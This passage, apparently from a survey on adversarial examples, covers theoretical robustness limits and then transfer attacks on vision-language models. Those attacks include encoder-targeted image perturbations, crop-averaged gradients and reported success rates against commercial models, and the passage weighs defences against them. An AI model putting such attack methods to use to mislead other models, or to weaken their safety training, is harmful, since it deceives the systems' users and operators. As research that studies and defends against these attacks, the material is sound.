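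Shafahi and colleagues also compared images of digits, which had 3,136 pixels, with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have nearly as many values (3,072). Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that the maximum possible robustness is lower for more varied classes, but networks may simply learn such classes less well. They conclude that the question of inevitability is "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

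### Measuring the limit on real images

Researchers have tried to measure how strongly concentration of measure restricts classifiers on real datasets. They look for a region E that contains at least a share α of the pictures, where a classifier would make its errors, and then add every picture within ε of it. The smallest share that the enlarged region can contain is

h(α, ε) = min P(E_ε), over all regions E with P(E) ≥ α.

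Suppose a classifier mislabels a fraction α of pictures, and let h be the smallest fraction of pictures that could then lie within a given small change of a mislabeled one. If h is close to 1, no classifier with that error rate can be robust. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h from samples using regions built from boxes or balls. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found better regions by dividing the space of pictures with a single flat cut. On artificial, normally distributed data for which h is known to be 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%.

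| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| Region found by Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Another region found by Mahloujifar and colleagues | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Region found by Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.3% |

A flat cut keeps errors far from most pictures when it runs across a direction in which pictures vary a lot. Suppose a classifier errs only on the brightest 5% of pictures. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can make a picture only slightly brighter, so the attack succeeds only on pictures that were already nearly bright enough. Gilmer and colleagues found the same pattern on the MNIST digits. With a cut across the direction of greatest variation, the error rate was 1% and the nearest error was 6.59 away on average. An ordinary network had an error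 rate of 0.7%, but its nearest error was only 1.3 away on average. With a cut across a direction of little variation, the error rate was only 0.01%, but the nearest error was 0.084 away on average.

The geometry of CIFAR-10 allows a robust accuracy of about 93.7%, far above what the best networks achieve. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not the main cause of vulnerability on the datasets they tested. Their result shows that an error region compatible with this accuracy exists, but not that a network can learn to classify every image outside it correctly.

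Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, made the estimate more realistic by requiring the errors to fall on ambiguous pictures. They used a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test picture, and defined a picture's label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people choosing the official label) + (share choosing the most popular other label).

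If 80% of people choose the official label "cat" and 15% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.35. The errors of leading robust networks had an average uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. When Zhang and Evans required an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, the estimated limit fell from 90% to 82% for classifiers with an ordinary error rate of 8%. The best network at the time reached 66%. Networks have since reached about 74%, which closes roughly half of the gap. The limit would be slightly higher for these newer networks, though, because they make fewer ordinary errors. The search may have missed better regions, and the 0.17 threshold comes from the mistakes of existing networks, so the 82% is a rough guide for similar networks and not a limit for all classifiers.

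Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a very small volume. They call this "concentration", but it is almost the opposite of concentration of measure. For pictures of CIFAR-10 size and an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, their bound on this volume is about 10⁻²⁴ of the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because a class that uses 98% of the range of each pixel value fills only about 10⁻²⁷ of the space of possible pictures.

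Concentrating each class in a small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same volume. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the classes are also separated, with rare exceptions, by more than twice the perturbation budget. They give the example of a class packed so densely on the sphere that Shafahi and colleagues' bound becomes vacuous, although a flat boundary classifies it robustly. If photographs of different objects are separated in this way, geometry does not make adversarial examples inevitable.

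*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, also judges that sphere geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. Geometry may still help explain why networks have them before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that several kinds of image network have adversarial examples when their parameters are still random.

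### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

A robust classifier could exist but take too much computation to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, showed that finding one need not require an impractical amount of data. Suppose a learner has a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. It can test every candidate against all allowed changes to its training examples and keep the best one. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 2³⁰⁷² candidates, the number of examples needed is proportional to 3,072, but the learner would have to test all 2³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with 925 digits.

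Clever algorithms often avoid exhaustive searches, so Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task on which a large family of algorithms cannot avoid them. In a few hidden directions, the two classes follow different patterns. Each pattern has the same average, variance and higher moments as bell-curve noise, up to a high order. In all other directions, both classes are pure noise. Someone who knows the hidden directions can classify the inputs robustly. Each input also has one extra entry, which serves as a fragile feature and is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A learner can easily use this entry to classify unaltered inputs, but an attacker can change it just as easily.

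The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages over the data. These include stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Almost every average looks the same for the two classes unless the algorithm happens to query the right hidden directions. Learning a robust classifier therefore requires a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of the dimension, even though a number of examples proportional to the dimension contains enough information.

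This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about computation, but it leaves open whether an algorithm outside the family could succeed. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), extended the argument to every polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The two classes are random strings of bits and strings from a generator based on N = pq, where p and q are secret prime numbers. The generator produces so few of the possible strings that a random string almost always differs from every one of them in many places. A robust classifier therefore exists, and someone who knows p and q can run it quickly.

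If the quadratic residuosity assumption holds, no single polynomial-time learner can do much better than guessing on all such tasks without the primes. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can tell whether certain numbers are remainders of perfect squares after division by N unless it knows the factors of N. As before, an extra entry that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lance Fortnow reported that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The refutation does not affect the statistical query result, which makes no such assumption. It also does not refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time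 algorithms. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than polynomial, as the best classical factoring methods already were. A large quantum computer could factor N quickly and would break the cryptographic version.

The main weakness of both results is that the tasks are artificial. The results show that robust learning can be infeasible even when ordinary learning is easy, but not that this is true of photographs. Bubeck and colleagues consider extending the results to natural data the most important open question, and a difficult one, because nobody agrees on how to describe the distribution of natural images mathematically.

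Limits on computation can also work against the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a learning problem with a classifier whose adversarial examples exist but are computationally hard to find. Today's image networks don't have this protection, since an attacker can usually find an adversarial example in a few gradient steps.

### People as a counterexample

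Human vision is the best evidence that a system can recognise objects and resist most known attacks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that people's judgements stayed highly stable when images were altered slightly to fool ordinary networks. This counts against the claim that every possible classifier must fail on such images. It is weaker evidence that a robust classifier can feasibly be learned, because evolution may have supplied much of this ability before a person sees anything.

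However, adversarial examples can also affect people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that examples that transfer strongly between networks also influence people who have only limited time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reported that subtle changes to images affect people. These effects may only make people slightly more likely to choose a particular answer, which is much weaker than making them confidently mistake an elephant for a clock.

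The *Wormholes* study found much larger effects with robust networks, which are trained to resist attacks. Small changes made with these networks strongly disrupted people's judgements and could steer them towards a chosen category. People were nearly as sensitive to these changes as the networks were. Robust networks seem to share more of people's weaknesses, so attacks on them transfer better to people.

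Other experiments tested whether people see adversarial images the way networks classify them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably anticipate the labels machines would give, even for pictures resembling television static, though guessing a machine's label is different from being fooled by the picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and to the limited choice of answers. When its experiments controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

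All these attacks on people rely on transfer, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. Networks also look more robust when testers use only transferred attacks, so people could be less robust to a direct attack than these experiments suggest. Salvatore and colleagues allow for this by claiming that human vision is far more robust, or at least that the changes that fool networks do not fool people.

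Some changes to a picture mislead people even when they have time to look. These changes lower the score a machine can be expected to reach, as with the human ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10, but a machine should still correctly classify the pictures that people recognise.

### What remains inevitable

No classifier can be robust on every possible picture. With a budget of 8/255, anyone can turn any picture into any other in at most 32 steps, each within the budget. If a classifier gives the two pictures different labels, its label must change during one of these steps, between two pictures within the budget of each other. Letting the classifier answer "don't know" only moves where its answer changes. The change need not produce an adversarial example if it happens among blurred mixtures that people cannot name either.

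No known theorem proves that every classifier must have adversarial examples for photographs that people recognise easily. The measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that much higher robust accuracy is possible. Human vision also supports this, although nobody has tested human vision with direct attacks.

The case that adversarial examples are inevitable is strongest for current training methods. Ordinary training does not penalise errors that almost never occur, and the predicted accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 levels off below 100%. The computational results suggest a reason why gradient-based training might never find a fully robust classifier, but it is still unknown whether they apply to natural images.

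## Models that read both images and text

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question together and answers in sentences instead of choosing a label. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way. The image-processing parts of such models can learn from billions of images, which makes them a practical test of whether very large training sets prevent adversarial examples.

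### How a picture reaches the language model

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of models that read both images and text. An image encoder, often taken from CLIP, turns the picture into lists of numbers. Most encoders are vision transformers, which first cut the picture into small squares. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. A connecting layer converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model writes an answer one piece of a word at a time. To save computation, developers often leave the encoder as it is and train only the connecting layer, so any weakness in the encoder carries over into the new model.

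In this design the language model never receives the pixels themselves. Write φ(x) for the encoder's output on a picture x, and let t be some other picture, the target. If φ(x + δ) equals φ(t), the language model receives the same input in both cases and cannot tell the two pictures apart. An attacker only needs to come close to this, and can search for a suitable change with gradients, as with a classifier:

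maximise cos(φ(x + δ), φ(t)) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The search requires neither labels nor the language model. Salvatore and colleagues found that the set of pictures CLIP matches to a single description extends in nearly every direction, so there are many pictures the search could find.

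### Why attacks carry over to commercial models

The encoders inside commercial models are secret, so attackers use public encoders as substitutes. They alter a picture until several public encoders place it near the target, and the attack transfers to the commercial model if its hidden encoder places the picture there too. Under both the fragile-feature and superposition explanations, such transfer should be common.

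How well an attack transfers also depends on how closely the encoders match. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, compared attacks made on different pairs of public encoders. Attacks made on two encoders that divide images into 32-pixel squares succeeded 70% of the time on Claude 3.7, while attacks made on two that use 14-pixel squares succeeded 6% of the time. On GPT-4o, the 14-pixel pair did better, succeeding 94% of the time compared with 79% for the 32-pixel pair. A commercial model can therefore resist an attack simply because its encoder differs from the ones the attacker used.

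Some of what an attack exploits depends on where the grid of squares happens to fall on the picture. Shifting the picture by a few pixels changes the content of every square, and so changes the gradients. Zhao and colleagues compared the gradients for pairs of overlapping crops from the same picture and found them nearly perpendicular (a cosine below 0.1) once the crops shared less than 80% of their combined area. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients over many crops. Averaging over K crops divides the variance of the unrelated contributions by K and preserves the direction the crops have in common. The averaged gradient depends less on one encoder's grid, so the attack is more likely to affect an encoder the attacker has never seen.

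### Results on current models

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of pictures with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol, 76% with GPT-6 Luna, 95% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 98% with Grok 4.7. They used 100 pairs of pictures, each with one picture to alter and one target. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. An attack counted as a success if an automatic judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated the model's answer at least 0.3 for similarity to the target, on a scale from 0 to 1.

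The figures for the GPT-6 models are approximate. Two other experiments in the paper, with the same stated settings, gave 68% and 69% for GPT-6 Astra, and results for GPT-6 Luna ranged from 58% to 76%. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. With a smaller budget of 8/255, success fell to 44% on GPT-6 Astra and 51% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and at 4/255 it fell to 13% and 20%. Grok 4.7 was much more vulnerable, with the attack succeeding 57% of the time even at 4/255.

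*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested slightly older models with an attack called VISTA, also at 16/255 and with a threshold of 0.3. VISTA covers parts of a picture to find which ones most affect a model's description, then concentrates the alteration there. A version that sends the target model 121 queries per picture while preparing the attack succeeded on 97% of pictures with GPT-5, 85% with Gemini-3.5-Flash and 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A version that queries only a public model reached 93%, 81% and 64%, so most of the effect comes from transfer alone.

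### What counts as success

A similarity of 0.3 is a loose standard. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy recalculated the success of the stronger version of VISTA with stricter thresholds:

| Similarity required | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

The loose threshold gives results close to human judgement. Three people who did not know the automatic scores judged whether each of 300 answers to attacked pictures matched the target. They accepted 77.7% of the answers, the automatic judge accepted 79.3%, and the two verdicts agreed in 93.7% of cases. Unrelated descriptions also rarely pass. AttackVLM, an older and much weaker attack, never scored above 5% in the main tests by Zhao and colleagues.

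The attacks usually make the model's answer match the attacker's target only roughly. Each target in the VISTA tests had three keywords, and GPT-5's answers covered at least one of them for 91% of pictures but all three for only 22%. With M-Attack-V2, answers covered every keyword for 20% of pictures on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. An attacker who wants the model to describe a panda as a dog will often succeed, but has much less control over what the model says the dog is doing or where it is.

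People notice some of the alterations. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 pictures, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked which ones had been altered. At 16/255, participants identified 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected 2% of the originals. At 8/255, they identified 27% and wrongly suspected 7%. The participants knew that some pictures had been altered, so people who are not looking for alterations would probably miss more. Someone can notice a strange texture and still recognise what a picture shows. The researchers did not ask participants what the pictures showed, so we don't know how many of the altered ones people would recognise correctly.

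### Are newer models harder to fool?

Both papers also tested M-Attack, an earlier attack from the same group as M-Attack-V2. Its results on successive models show no steady trend:

| Developer | Older model (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | Newer model (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 96% | GPT-6 Astra: 40%, GPT-6.1 Sol: 40% |
| Google | Gemini-3.5-Flash: 81% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 88% |
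| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 9% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 85% |

OpenAI's newer models are harder to fool with this attack, Google's are about the same, and Anthropic's newer model is far easier to fool. The papers used different target pictures and different judges (GPT-4o for the older models), so small differences mean little. However, Zhao and colleagues also ran M-Attack on GPT-5, and it succeeded 98% of the time at low reasoning effort, close to the 96% in the other paper. A stricter judge is unlikely to explain the fall to 40%, because the same judge counted 85% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as successful.

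M-Attack-V2 reports similarly mixed results in a single paper. The attack's success rate fell from 100% on GPT-5 to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, barely changed between Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (95%), and rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Even the low figures may be a poor measure of a model's underlying robustness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted 91% of M-Attack pictures but 36% of VISTA pictures made without querying it. GPT-6 Astra resisted 60% of M-Attack pictures, 40% of M-Attack-V2 pictures, and 27% of those made after Zhao and colleagues added two other kinds of public model to the encoders they attacked. As with classifiers, a transferred attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Outsiders cannot attack the encoder directly, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI made it more robust or merely changed it.

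### Can longer reasoning correct the error?

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and letting them reason for longer helps against some text attacks. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found success rates for several such attacks fell towards zero as OpenAI's o1 reasoned for longer. With altered pictures, the success rate fell only from 46% to 39%. The pictures came from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered within 16/255 to fool commercial models. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is an easier goal for an attacker than making the model describe a chosen scene.

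Later models benefit even less from reasoning. Against GPT-5, M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 93% at high, while M-Attack-V2 succeeded 100%, 96% and 99% of the time. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack succeeded on 10% of pictures with extended reasoning and 9% without it, and the transfer version of VISTA succeeded on 60% with it and 64% without it. On 100 pictures, differences this small could be chance. Zhao and colleagues also describe answers in which OpenAI's o3 flagged part of a picture as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but still gave a final description close to the attacker's target.

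The likely reason is that these models reason from the encoder's output, so more reasoning cannot restore useful information that the attack has removed from it. McDonald and colleagues illustrate this with an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. They asked three vision-language models to describe the picture and gave only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to choose a label. A model with an ordinary encoder described a colourful abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" after both short and long reasoning. A model with a highly robust encoder described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose "redshank", another bird, after short reasoning and the correct "American coot" after long reasoning.

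### Training the encoder on attacked pictures

Developers can adversarially train the encoder on its own and then connect it to the language model again. One method, FARE, uses the original encoder's output as the answer to aim for:

min over φ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ].

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the one being trained. The attack alters a picture to move φ's output as far as possible from φ₀'s output for the unaltered picture, and training reduces that distance. The method needs no labels, so it can use any collection of pictures.

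Delta2, a much larger effort, uses attacks from the start. Its developers trained a CLIP encoder on attacked pictures and their captions at the scale of the web, then also attacked the pictures while teaching the complete model to follow instructions about them. McDonald and colleagues compare the results for three versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on two captioning tasks (COCO and Flickr30k) and two question-answering tasks:

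| Score under attack | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no adversarial training | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| With FARE, trained at 2/255 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 9.1 | 20.1 |
| With Delta2, trained at 8/255 | 95.4 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 32.4 | 61.5 |

The average combines scores for captions and for answers to questions, so it is useful for ranking the models but is not a percentage of correct responses. The gap between FARE and Delta2 does not isolate the effect of the extra data, because Delta2 also used a larger training budget and attacked the complete model.

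The more robust models were less accurate on unaltered pictures. On the original versions of the Attack-Bard photographs, LLaVA-1.5 chose the right label out of 30 for 69.5% of pictures, compared with 61.5% for the FARE version and 62.0% for the Delta2 version. Web-scale training on attacked pictures therefore produced far more robustness than FARE, with about the same loss of ordinary accuracy. Extra training pictures reduced this loss for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

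Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder often significantly damages performance on ordinary pictures. They try to reduce this damage with AdPO, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. AdPO adapts a method that developers use to teach language models which of two answers people prefer. The model describes both the original picture and an attacked version of it. Training then makes the first description more likely when the model is given the original, and the second less likely when it is given the attacked version.

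However, making a wrong description less likely does not by itself teach the model the right one, so a second part of the training makes the correct description more likely for the attacked picture. Liu and colleagues train only the encoder, using a small language model of 450 million parameters, and then attach it to larger language models. This keeps the computation needed close to that of earlier methods. They report better robustness than those methods, with ordinary performance "almost intact".

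Filtering a picture before it reaches the model takes fewer resources, but the evidence for it is weak. VISTA's success rate on GPT-5 stayed at 90% or more after JPEG compression, but fell from 94% to 56% with a filter that averages neighbouring pixels, in a test on 50 pictures. A diffusion model can also remove the alteration by adding noise to a picture and then cleaning it up. At a strong setting, this reduced M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-4o from 99% to 7%, but Zhao and colleagues note that such cleaning comes close to generating a new picture. The experiments did not measure accuracy on ordinary pictures after filtering. The attackers also had not designed their alterations to survive the filters, and an attacker who did so might succeed more often.

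### Reasoning with a robust encoder

McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra reasoning protects a model more when its training data better reflect what attacked pictures contain. They tested this on Attack-Bard by asking models either to answer immediately or to describe the picture and then answer. The three versions of LLaVA chose from 30 labels.

| Accuracy, immediate answer → with reasoning | Original pictures | Attacked pictures |
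|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| With FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| With Delta2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, reasoning gained ordinary LLaVA 6.5 points and the FARE version 9.5, a difference of six pictures out of 200. Significance testing exaggerates this difference, because only the gains of the two robust models were statistically significant at the 1% level. A more telling difference is that attacks cut the benefit of reasoning for ordinary LLaVA from 12.5 points to 6.5 but left it unchanged for the robust versions.

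Greater size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues gave the full list of 1,000 ImageNet labels to two much larger models that had no such training. Llama-3.2-Vision, with 90 billion parameters, fell from 63.5% accuracy on the original pictures to 27.0% on the attacked ones, and reasoning raised the second figure by only half a point. Qwen-2.5-VL, with 72 billion, fell from 57.0% to 13.0%, and reasoning raised the second figure to 18.0%.

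McDonald and colleagues also worked with InternVL 3.5, a model built to reason at length. Thousands of extra words of reasoning helped it significantly on attacked pictures only after they made its encoder more robust. For one attacked photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the robust version's reasoning contained 28 mentions of the snout, compared with four in the original version's. The original version's reasoning also included a statement that the snout was absent, and its answer was wrong.

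But models that started out more robust did not always gain more from reasoning. When McDonald and colleagues trained the InternVL encoder with a smaller attack budget, the model was more accurate on attacked pictures after minimal reasoning, but longer reasoning helped less. The model was also less accurate on ordinary pictures. They suggest that training had already provided most of the improvement that reasoning could provide.

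The models differed more clearly under white-box attacks. In these tests, McDonald and colleagues repeated the part of the prompt that told the model to trust a written description over the picture, rather than lengthening the reasoning. They counted the PGD steps an attacker needed to force a chosen wrong answer. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, five repetitions raised the average from 5.7 steps to 7.0 for ordinary LLaVA and from 18.8 to 27.2 for the FARE version. The attacker could not break the Delta2 version within 100 steps at that budget. At 64/255, the repetitions raised the Delta2 version's average from 25.4 steps to 63.2.

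A higher step count slows an attack but does not prevent it. But with the Delta2 version, some successful attacks changed what the picture showed. The attacker had to give a football visible corners to make the model classify it as a cube. A person might be unsure what such a picture shows, as with the invalid pictures from CIFAR-10.

### Harder to define and harder to measure

Altered images can also weaken a model's safety training, so that it gives answers it would otherwise refuse. It is hard to tell whether such an attack has succeeded. Attacks on image classifiers are a simpler problem, because the threat model defines exactly what an attacker may do and success means a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on adversarial attacks has moved on to the harder problems while the simpler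 one remains largely unsolved.

Attacks on language models are hard to define precisely, because whether an answer is harmful depends on context and opinion, and researchers usually let the attacker write any text. This also makes good defences harder to build. Programs can use gradients to find effective changes to pixels, but gradients work poorly for choosing words, and people still find better text attacks by hand than programs do. A developer therefore cannot generate strong new attacks at every step of adversarial training.

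Evaluation has become harder as well. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but it can make mistakes, and the attack can work on it too. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge will score well even if both models miss the same harmful answers. A model can also look safe by refusing everything, so a fair test must measure its usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies update commercial models without notice, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

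Rando and colleagues acknowledge other views. The new problems may be harder because they are closer to real security risks. Stopping a model from ever doing one particular thing could be easier than making it label every picture correctly. A defence that works most of the time may be good enough in practice.

Attacks on vision-language models resemble attacks on classifiers in that the attacker's limits are exact and gradients guide the search. As with the newer problems, though, success is hard to measure. VISTA's success rate on GPT-5, for example, is 97% or 28% depending on the similarity required. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand adversarial attacks choose narrow problems with exact definitions. Asking a vision-language model to pick a label from a list, as McDonald and colleagues did, removes the need for a judge, but it tests only a small part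 of what the model can do.

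## Attacks of a kind not trained on

Adversarial training protects a model against the changes in its threat model, but an attacker can try others. For example, the classifiers that Zimmerli and colleagues trained on masks did worse on masks in new colours. A developer can try to anticipate more attacks, or add each new attack to the training data once somebody finds it. How well either approach works depends on how far protection extends beyond the attacks used in training.

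### Foreseen and unforeseen attacks

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) compares two threat models. The source S(x) is the set of altered versions of a picture x that the developer trains on. The target T(x) is the set that the attacker can use. An attack is foreseen if T lies inside S, and unforeseen if T contains all of S and more. For example, if the developer trains on small pixel changes but the attacker bends the picture, T consists of both the versions with small pixel changes and the bent versions.

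Write L_N(f) for the average loss of a network f when an attacker picks the worst input in a threat model N. For a foreseen attack, L_T can never exceed L_S, so a developer who does well on S is safe. For an unforeseen attack, L_T is at least as large as L_S and may be far larger. If L̂_S is the loss under attack on the training pictures, the total shortfall has two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)].

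The second bracket compares new pictures with training pictures under the same attack, and more training pictures shrink it. The first bracket measures how much worse the model does under a different attack. It can stay large even with unlimited training pictures if the developer uses only the old attack on them.

### How much robustness carries over

Dai and colleagues bound the first bracket by splitting the network into a feature extractor h and a classifier g that reads the features. The variation of h over a threat model N is the average, over pictures, of the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions:

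V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

If the output of g changes by at most σ per unit change in the features, and the loss by at most ρ per unit change in that output, then

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T).

The reason is that T contains S, so the features of the worst input in T differ from those of any input in S by at most the variation. In most of the paper's experiments, the "features" are the network's final class scores, so σ is 1, and for cross-entropy ρ is √2. A variation of 0.5 then allows the loss to rise by up to 0.71. On a single picture, that rise would lower the correct label's probability from 90% to 44%.

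A developer who does not know T cannot measure V(h, T). The developer can use the bound only if some increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, guarantees that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h that training might produce. Dai and colleagues proved that such a function exists for a class of linear feature extractors when both threat models limit the size of pixel changes. In ordinary training, S contains only the unaltered picture, no matter how many photographs are used. The variation over S is then zero for every network, including fragile ones, so in general no such function exists.

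When s does exist, the bound implies that the best choice among networks that resist S equally well is the one whose features vary least within S. Dai and colleagues applied this rule to adversarial training by adding a penalty on variation. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, then tested it against an attacker who could also use a budget of 12/255, an ℓ₂ attack, a slight bending of the picture or a shift in its colours.

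| Accuracy | Unaltered | Attack trained on | With bending added | With all attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 49.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| With the penalty | 72.7% | 49.9% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

Two networks with the same robust accuracy on the attack they trained on can therefore have very different accuracy on other attacks. Colour shifts alone did no extra damage to either network, so an unforeseen attack can be harmless. The penalty also lowered standard accuracy by 13 points.

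The penalty lowered standard accuracy much less when combined with a better choice of S. Perceptual adversarial training limits attacks by an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. With a ResNet-50, doubling that limit raised accuracy under a similar mix of attacks from 2.1% to 27.8%, but lowered standard accuracy from 86.6% to 71.6%. Keeping the smaller limit and adding the penalty gave 24.9% accuracy under attack and 85.1% standard accuracy.

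Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that nobody knows whether a suitable s exists for neural networks. In several hundred saved versions of ResNet-18, variation over the target stayed below a fixed multiple of variation over the source. But those comparisons covered only ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ changes, which are more like each other than like bending.

### A benchmark of unfamiliar attacks

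Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to measure, on larger pictures, how well networks resist kinds of attack they were not trained on. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one of eight attacks at one of several strengths. Six of the attacks serve as the unforeseen ones: ℓ₁ changes (which limit the sum of all pixel changes), elastic bending, changes made inside the JPEG compression format, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. All six use gradients to find the most damaging version, such as the most misleading brightness for each snowflake.

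The score for an attack is the network's total accuracy across six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best accuracy that adversarial training on that attack achieves. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as if its developer had foreseen the attack and trained against it.

| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ | Score, ℓ₂ | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
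| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, up to 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ₂, best strength | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training against one kind of change helps against others, since even the worst adversarially trained network in the table scores more than twice as high as the ordinary one. But raising the ℓ∞ training budget beyond about 8/255 lowered the unforeseen score while the ℓ∞ score was still rising. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have mistaken this for progress. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had begun to overfit to ℓ∞ changes and lose robustness to other kinds.

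The best average score was only about 50, but for each attack, some network in the study scored above 80, and often above 90.

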